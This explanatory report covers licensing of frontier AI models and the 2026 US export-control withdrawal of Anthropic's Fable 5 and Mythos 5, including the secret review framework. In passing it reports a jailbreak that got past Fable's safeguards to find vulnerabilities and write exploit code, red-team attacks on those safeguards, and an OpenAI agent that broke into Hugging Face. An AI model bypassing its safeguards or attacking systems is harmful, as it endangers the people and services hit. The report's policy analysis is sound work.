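# Licensing frontier AI models: design, safety standards and the cost of unclear rules

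## What it means to license an AI model

A licence for an AI model is official permission that a developer must hold before it lets other people use the model. Governments already license drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. People have argued since at least 2023 about whether to license the most capable AI systems too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that OpenAI itself advocated licensing for powerful models that year.

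No US statute requires AI models to be licensed. But in June 2026 the federal government used export law to remove two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from public use, and it has since influenced when at least one other company could release its own. Whether this counts as licensing depends on how the term is defined, because it can refer to several quite different controls.

### Frontier models, weights and remote access

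The argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this definition a "moving relative benchmark", since a model can leave the frontier without changing. Legislators tend to prefer a measure they can count. California's 2025 transparency law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instead defines a "covered frontier model" by ability, as one whose skill at cyber operations passes a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets.

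Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model in private, retrain it, and avoid the developer's safeguards, such as filters, refusals and account monitoring. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

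With remote access, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, while users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off for everybody within hours. A licensing authority can therefore mostly reverse a mistaken approval of remote access, which it cannot do once weights are published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how US courts might treat AI restrictions, accordingly separates three points at which a government could require approval: before training, before the release of weights, and before remote access begins.

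A licence that applies only at release does not cover anything that happens earlier. Under the California law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving it to an outside tester does not count, nor does the developer's own use. A release licence would not have covered the AI experiments that led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in the summer of 2026. Those experiments involved models that no company had yet released, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*.

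### Forms of control

A control's strength is better judged by who has to act first, and by what happens if the authority never replies, than by the control's name.

| Form of control | Who must act first | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes information | The release goes ahead |
| Notification | The developer informs the authority | The release goes ahead |
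| Voluntary testing | The developer agrees to give testers access | The developer remains legally free to release |
| Release licence | The developer applies | The model stays unreleased, unless the law treats a missed deadline as consent |
| Export licence | The government puts the item under control; the developer then applies | The transfer stays forbidden |
| Recall | The authority demands withdrawal | The model stays available |

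California's law is a disclosure law. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. No official approves the report, but the state can seek penalties afterwards, for instance over a materially false statement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this design on the grounds that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for more evidence may leave society exposed. The state therefore first makes companies produce the evidence and equips itself to check it.

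The European Union's AI Act adds a duty to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must do so within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's threshold for computing power or high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the regulated class. The Commission can also designate a model as part of that class if nobody reported it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

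The official American approach is voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), issued in June, adds a framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", a vetted group of early users. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger.

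The Center for American Progress has the opposite worry, that no company dares to decline. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its product to export controls will probably wait for approval even where the law lets it go ahead without it. Silence then has the same effect as a refusal, which moves the arrangement down a row in the table even though no law has changed. This is the main reason critics call the American system "de facto" licensing, and on the test of silence they have a point.

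A true release licence openly makes the developer responsible for demonstrating safety, through testing and analysis, before it gets permission to market a model. Mark and Scher call this approval regulation. A government need not start with such a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path that begins with advance notice of large training runs, moves to compulsory risk assessments, and might eventually lead to preapproval like that already required for rocket launches.

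An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or share it with a foreign person. It is formally narrower than a release licence because it does not restrict domestic customers, but it can be harsher in practice. It can cover sharing inside a company as well as sales, and a service with users everywhere may have no quick way to block only foreign users. The June directive barred people who were not US citizens from Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access altogether.

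Recall comes last because it undoes a release that has already happened. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may first open a structured dialogue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office prefers to begin with such a dialogue. American legislators have shown little interest in similar powers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Recall also depends on remote access, because ordering a company to stop serving a model does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

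### Threshold, standard, evaluation and decision rule

Any of these controls needs a coverage threshold, which determines who the rule applies to. A licence also needs a safety standard, which states the level of risk or protection the model must meet; an evaluation, which measures the model against that standard; and a decision rule, which specifies what happens after each result. People often confuse these elements.

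Suppose a law's threshold for requiring a licence is that a model can complete a given share of hacking tasks on a government test. The standard is that an ordinary member of the public must be unable to obtain a working attack on a power grid from the model. For the evaluation, a team of hired attackers spends two weeks trying to get past the safeguards to check whether the model meets that standard. Under the decision rule, if the team finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many harmful tasks, the developer must fix it before release. If the team finds none, the developer gets the licence.

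Executive Order 14409 covers only part of this. It provides for a classified process to measure cyber capabilities and has the director of the NSA set the threshold. It contains no standard for a model that crosses the threshold, and no rule for what the government should do after its 30 days of access. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, praised the benchmark as a basis for a future mandatory regime. That seems right, but a test of how well a model hacks can show only that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, not how much protection it needs before release.

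California's law has all four parts of a licensing system, but the state sets only the threshold. Each large developer writes its own risk limits, picks its own tests and decides whether to release its model.

### Four questions a developer asks

Regulatory uncertainty means that a developer doesn't know whether a rule applies to it, what it must show to comply, when and how the decision will come, or under what authority that decision can be made or undone.

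Strictness and uncertainty are separate burdens, and a government can impose either without the other. Building permits show the difference. In a town with a building code, a builder can look up how wide the stairs must be and what wiring the inspector will accept. Even if the code is very strict, the builder can estimate the cost of complying, design to it, and contest a refusal by pointing to a clause. If a second town requires a permit but has no code, its inspector can visit the finished house and say only "not yet". The builder doesn't know whether the problem is the stairs, the wiring or a dispute with the mayor, and can't tell the bank when anyone will move in. The builder would face this uncertainty even if the second town approved more houses than the first.

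The American arrangement of 2026 does badly on all four questions, though worse on some than others. On coverage, the law firm Freshfields warned that developers would have little idea where a classified threshold falls. The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, which helps somewhat, but by then the developer may have spent most of the money. California at least tries to address this problem. Its Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply.

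In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) stated that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The voluntary framework that agencies finished in August may set out those requirements. As of mid-October, however, the administration had not released it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to the document.

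Under the order, the government may hold a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. No deadline applies to the next step, release to everyone else, which matters most commercially.

The government's legal authority is the least clear element. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, yet ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government relied on verbal evidence and that the industry could not reasonably have expected it to use this tool. The order also offers no way to contest a decision, since its closing section states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

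The NSA has a decent reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments could learn what worries the agency. But developers can be told what standards their models must meet without seeing the tests, just as learner drivers know the rules of the road without knowing the test route.

### The case for and the case against

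Supporters of licensing start from the risk of irreversible harm. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster (the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon) and argue that with AI this may be too late. The danger is no longer hypothetical, since Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Disclosure and voluntary testing can reveal such a capability, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that even Anthropic, which lost the most from the June order to withdraw its models, holds that government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

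Opponents doubt that any agency can keep up with AI, and Mark and Scher concede that administrative procedure may be too slow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, favors mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Another concern is that officials could abuse their power over licenses. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that they would withhold approval to extract political concessions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president who grants early access to one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other's.

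## How the United States came to approve model releases in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. Anthropic kept it from the public and shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. When the company planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Officials were trying to influence who could use a commercial model before they had written any procedure for doing so.

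This was a change of course for Trump, who had campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 AI order. The Center for American Progress points out that the order contained only two main categories of regulation for AI and cloud companies. By May 4, officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had just held two meetings about the security risks of models like Mythos, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups.

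CAISI then signed its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first to beat China. None of this yet gave the government a say over public releases.

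### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the order that Trump signed on June 2 concerns defense against hackers. As printed in the Federal Register, it gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Another provision aims to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This focus on defense is why the order includes "trusted partners". A model that finds flaws helps whoever gets it first, so early access for selected partners gives defenders a head start.

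Section 3, which deals with releases, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework. Before deciding which models count as covered, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

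The 30 days of government access come with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The framework also lets a developer work with the government to choose the trusted partners. This provision has drawn less attention than the 30 days but may matter as much, because it gives officials a say in which companies use the strongest tools first.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing and any mandatory "preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer covers only "this section". Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give federal agencies. An agency with legal power to stop a release could therefore still do so without contradicting the text of the order.

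Just Security argued that the president could not have gone further by order alone, because a compulsory permit would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without plausible statutory backing, it argued, the courts would have blocked the permit requirement at once. The Commerce Department instead turned to its existing powers over exports.

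### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

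So the government knew the model was coming, but it is harder to establish whether it was content with the launch. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unsigned repost of news coverage, reports that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Anthropic mentions no such request in its two public accounts. If the report is right, the letter that followed escalated an existing disagreement. That would help explain why the letter was sent, but would not clarify what the company had to do.

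The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

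Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), identifies the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that administration officials also worried more broadly about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. On June 30 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

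These two reasons call for different remedies. A developer can repair a gap in its safeguards, and an authority can check the repair. If the objection is to the model's capabilities themselves, only a weaker model would resolve it. The letter, as Anthropic describes it, was unclear about which of the two the company had to address.

Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, an argument that depends on what a jailbreak proves about risk. It did not think a narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It complied, but called the affair a misunderstanding. It added that it supports a power to block releases, but that this power belongs in a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Brennan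 Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

### The terms on which access returned

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

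In the meantime the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the technique in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the blocked requests go to an older model. However, it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing center, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that opinion covered the old safeguards too, the government's own testers may not have shared the alarm that led to the letter. But the only account of CAISI's opinion here is Anthropic's, and the company has a commercial interest in defending its product.

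The settlement required more than the repair. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan summarizes. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

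The mention of future models matters most, because a dispute over one bypass in one product ended in a continuing obligation that covers products Anthropic has not yet built. The condition "if circumstances change" is also very loose, since the government could invoke it even if Anthropic had done everything it promised.

Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own commitments:

- When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand during the tests.
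- The company investigates significant jailbreaks quickly, notifies the government and shares the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials also see its threat reports before publication.
- It sets up teams for joint research with the government and contributes computing power.
- It works with the government and its competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

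The last item is an admission that no such standard existed yet. Neither Anthropic's list nor the reported terms of Lutnick's letter specify a test result that would entitle the company to release its next model, or a deadline for officials to reply.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A licensing official might use the same terms. Some European lawmakers saw Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

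### Was it retaliation?

The Defense Department had already been fighting since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a dispute that reached the federal courts. The Center for American Progress traces the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI services on classified systems, and notes that OpenAI signed a contract with the department soon afterwards. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy accuses the administration of punishing AI companies for holding "red lines" on the use of their technology.

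The way officials handled the June letter adds to the suspicion. They gave Anthropic no written details, and they acted on a capability that, according to the company, rival models also had, but withdrew only Anthropic's.

Other facts count against retaliation as the motive. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, first raised the alarm. Anthropic never alleged retaliation in its public statements on the episode, and later spoke of a "constructive resolution". The government gave the models back in under three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute went on. Two weeks after the letter, it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Even the Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

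Based on the public evidence, alarm over security explains the letter at least as well as a grudge does. With a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed a test that its competitors passed, which would have made the motive much easier to determine.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5. The company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At their request, it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release to users as "bad news".

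The request did not come with an export order, as far as either side has disclosed. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it agreed because it thought cooperation was the fastest way to a general release. It also objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

The preview covered three models, and the reasons for restricting them cannot have been equally strong. Sol, the largest, was OpenAI's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety policy. Terra, the middle model, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which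 was already on the market, at half the price. Luna was a fast, cheap model for lighter work. OpenAI does not explain why the limits applied to all three. The government may have asked for that, or the company may have preferred to launch the family together.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days. In the view of the Center for American Progress, this clearance turned government approval of public releases into a practice.

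OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic, which had received an order after its launch. OpenAI received a request before launch, so customers did not lose a product they were already using. But OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that very likely played some part in its answer.

### A framework that only its participants have seen

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework on time. The official would not disclose its contents. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the official replied that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it "to everyone".

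The next day White House staff went through the text with companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have had to rely largely on memory.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the text defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later paraphrased the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

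This differs from the order, under which a model qualifies based on its measured cyber capabilities. Officials may use the classified threshold to decide what counts as a national security risk, which would make the two definitions consistent, but this is unclear from the reports.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can reverse their release. Its text also rules out reading it as a restriction on these models after release. The exclusion may reflect the influence of Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, champions open models and had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Axios reports the meeting but not its outcome.

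During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more informative because late training and safeguards can change what users can do with a model. It also means that any problems the reviewers find will emerge when the developer is nearly ready to sell the model.

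In September, Axios' sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly when unreleased models cause harm, though an OpenAI agent had by then broken into Hugging Face. A White House official responded only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

The secrecy most directly affects companies that were not briefed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that these developers might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Allied governments were also uncertain. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners, and in October Conner still considered it an open question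 whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause another source of public information, its reports on the models it reviews, while the administration implemented the order.

OpenAI's next major release, Astra, was out by early September. It was the company's first model to reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy. Officials had delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol even though it stayed below that level. There may be a good explanation, such as better safeguards or a successful review, but outsiders cannot check whether officials judged the two models by the same standard without access to the framework or CAISI's reports.

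### The campaign to publish the framework

Pressure to release the text came from several directions. Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance on the day of the August briefing (Gioino, 2026). On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right wrote to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, welcomed the effort to advance AI safely but said a framework for reviewing frontier models "must be public". Semafor linked the growing pressure for release to the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra.

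On September 1, Protect Democracy had sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the arrangement. The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the government had blacked out nearly everything of interest except the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

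The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined in a letter to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Three months after the framework was completed, developers who had not been briefed still could not read the terms for volunteering.

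### The September accord

While the lawsuit was under way, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Unlike the framework, it became public the same day, when Trump posted it on Truth Social. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

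The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, and a board committee reviews the findings of the internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He also planned to name about ten people to a committee to oversee the effort. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law over time.

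None of the four steps requires government permission for a release. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, which may have commercial reasons to proceed. The accord therefore looks like a return to self-regulation, and Duball reads it that way. But it does not replace the August framework or stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

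### Why critics on left and right call it licensing

Critics on both the right and the left have made this charge. When Trump signed the order, one critic argued that its voluntary testing program was really an involuntary system of preapproval. In a June 26 post published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, the same critic wrote that the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 seemed to have proved the point. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same view in August, conceding that no single step amounted to licensing but arguing that together the steps did.

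Even before the order existed, the James Madison Institute feared that the government would extract concessions from developers, because a developer earns nothing from a new model until it can release it. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* focused more on the lack of rules, describing how the administration intervened company by company even though Trump had promised to keep government out of the industry's way.

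The administration's answer rests on the word "voluntary" and on section 3(c). The answer is legally fair, because the order does not require anyone to submit a model. Officials can also point out that both restrictions were short and that they eventually approved all the models. But Lutnick himself used the word "approve" to describe what the government did with Fable 5, and the disclaimer is of little help to a company that has to wait for approval.

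"Licensing" accurately describes what happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. It is less certain that licensing has become a standing requirement for every frontier model, because the documents that would show this remain private. The clearest evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer that refused a government request, released its model anyway and faced no consequences. The nearest known case is Fable 5, and if Anthropic did refuse to pause its launch, that case suggests the framework is not voluntary.

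## Using export controls as a licence

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market in one evening because export law already contains a working licensing system, with an agency to run it and prison terms for violations. The system covers goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's job is to decide which foreigners may have American technology, which is quite different from deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

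### The ordinary route to an export licence

An exporter works through five questions and can usually answer the first four from published rules, without talking to an official.

The first question is whether the export regulations apply to the item. They apply to nearly everything inside the United States, to American items abroad and to some foreign products made with American technology. They mostly exclude information that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer that publishes its model's weights is generally not subject to them.

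The exporter next classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. The code for AI model weights, while it existed, was 4E091, with the 4 standing for computers and the E for technology. An item that falls under the regulations but has no entry is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 exports need no licence.

The exporter then checks the destination, the user and the use. A chart shows which destinations require a licence for each kind of item. A buyer on a government blacklist, or a forbidden use such as missile work, can trigger a licence requirement even for EAR99 goods. If a requirement applies, the fourth question is whether a published exception removes it.

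Exporters have to apply for a licence only if no exception covers them. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Under a 1995 executive order, the government should settle the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for certain kinds of information.

So the ordinary route is fairly clear about coverage and timing but offers almost no guidance on safety. Licensing officers judge who will receive an item and how they might use it. The regulations don't specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks, and a developer doesn't meet any condition for a licence by strengthening its safeguards.

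### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter lets BIS skip most of this. The agency privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence, and the letter itself creates the requirement, whether or not the item is on the list.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters usually concerned particular Chinese customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and broader public rules often followed. Nvidia, for example, received a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, and BIS published a general rule six weeks later.

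Speed and secrecy make sense for that purpose, since a public notice would give the buyer time to stock up. Such a letter also requires little of the exporter, which knows the customer's name and can hold back the shipment. The June letter applied the same tool to a service that hundreds of millions of people were already using, and it covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security found nothing novel in the tool but called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

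### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic invoked two sources of authority. The most detailed public analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out both.

One possible legal basis is the part of the Export Control Reform Act numbered section 4817(b)(1) in the US Code. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It helps the government that the statute expressly lists informing a person that a licence is required as one way to impose such a control. But the power covers technologies that federal agencies have already identified through a process, set out earlier in the same section, that includes public notice and comment. BIS asked the public about AI in 2018, as one broad category among many candidates. If the agencies never went on to identify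 frontier models, this basis looks weak.

The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item under the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this finding of risk had a factual basis, given press reports on the models' offensive abilities.

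The remedy was much broader than the risk. The government used a provision about certain countries' military intelligence services to impose a licence requirement that covered a programmer in Canada and Anthropic's own staff. The government could answer that a spy can open an account from anywhere, so a rule limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade from the first day. That is a fair argument for a broad emergency order lasting a few days, but it is less convincing for employees, whom the company has vetted and can monitor.

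### A model as technology, and access as an export

Both grounds presuppose that Anthropic was exporting a controlled item. The government had never taken that position about a model that people use over the internet.

Export law covers commodities, software and technology, and it defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else. The drawings for a jet engine are technology because an engineer needs them to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify the items that Fable or Mythos would be needed to develop, produce or use. The word "models" appears in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996 and plainly had nothing to do with AI. Earlier controls and proposals dealt with weights or source code, so treating the model itself as the controlled item was new.

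Commerce probably labelled the model "technology" so that the controls would cover sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. When a company shares technology or source code with a foreign national there, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". They do not treat sharing compiled, ready-to-run software in the same way.

The second step departed further from past practice. BIS had long held that a company exports nothing by letting foreigners remotely use software on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, software key or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion, which held that the regulations do not cover selling computing capacity over a network. A 2011 opinion applied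 similar reasoning to the foreign nationals who administer a cloud provider's systems, and BIS reaffirmed its view in 2014. All three opinions were still on its website in late June 2026. On this reading, someone in Paris who sends Fable a question and gets text back receives no export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's machines.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion of export law to the "mere usage" of models. The government can reply that advisory opinions do not bind an agency forever, and that the old ones concerned rented computers and ordinary business software, whereas a frontier model can write code for a cyberattack for anyone who asks.

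Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading along these lines, in which BIS is concerned with the models' offensive output and claims no control over AI models in general. This would be easier to defend, since the regulations already control some tools for breaking into computers. But it would also justify much less, because if the controlled item is attack code, the natural remedy is to stop the model from providing it, which is what Fable's safeguards were for.

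### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Suppose a Chicago insurer has built Fable into its claims software. When a clerk uses the software, it sends a request under the insurer's account, and Anthropic's servers reply. Anthropic knows which account sent the request but has no way to know that the clerk is a Brazilian on a work visa, or that an automated agent sent the next hundred requests for an office in Manila.

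Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that compliance had to cover people who log in directly as well as programs that call the model automatically, internal tools that embed it, and products that switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it. If a foreign employee could reach Fable through any of these, the deemed-export rule could apply.

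Checking passports would not have fully solved the problem either. The regulations' term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and some refugees, so a company needs to know immigration status as well as citizenship. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so relying on a nearly accurate filter is risky. With hundreds of millions of users, a filter that is wrong 1% of the time misjudges several million people.

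Blocking by location would have been far easier, because online services do it routinely, if imperfectly. The government instead based the rule on nationality and made it effective at once, so the only option Anthropic could be sure was lawful also cut off Americans. Officials may not have intended this, but they could have found out by asking the company beforehand.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

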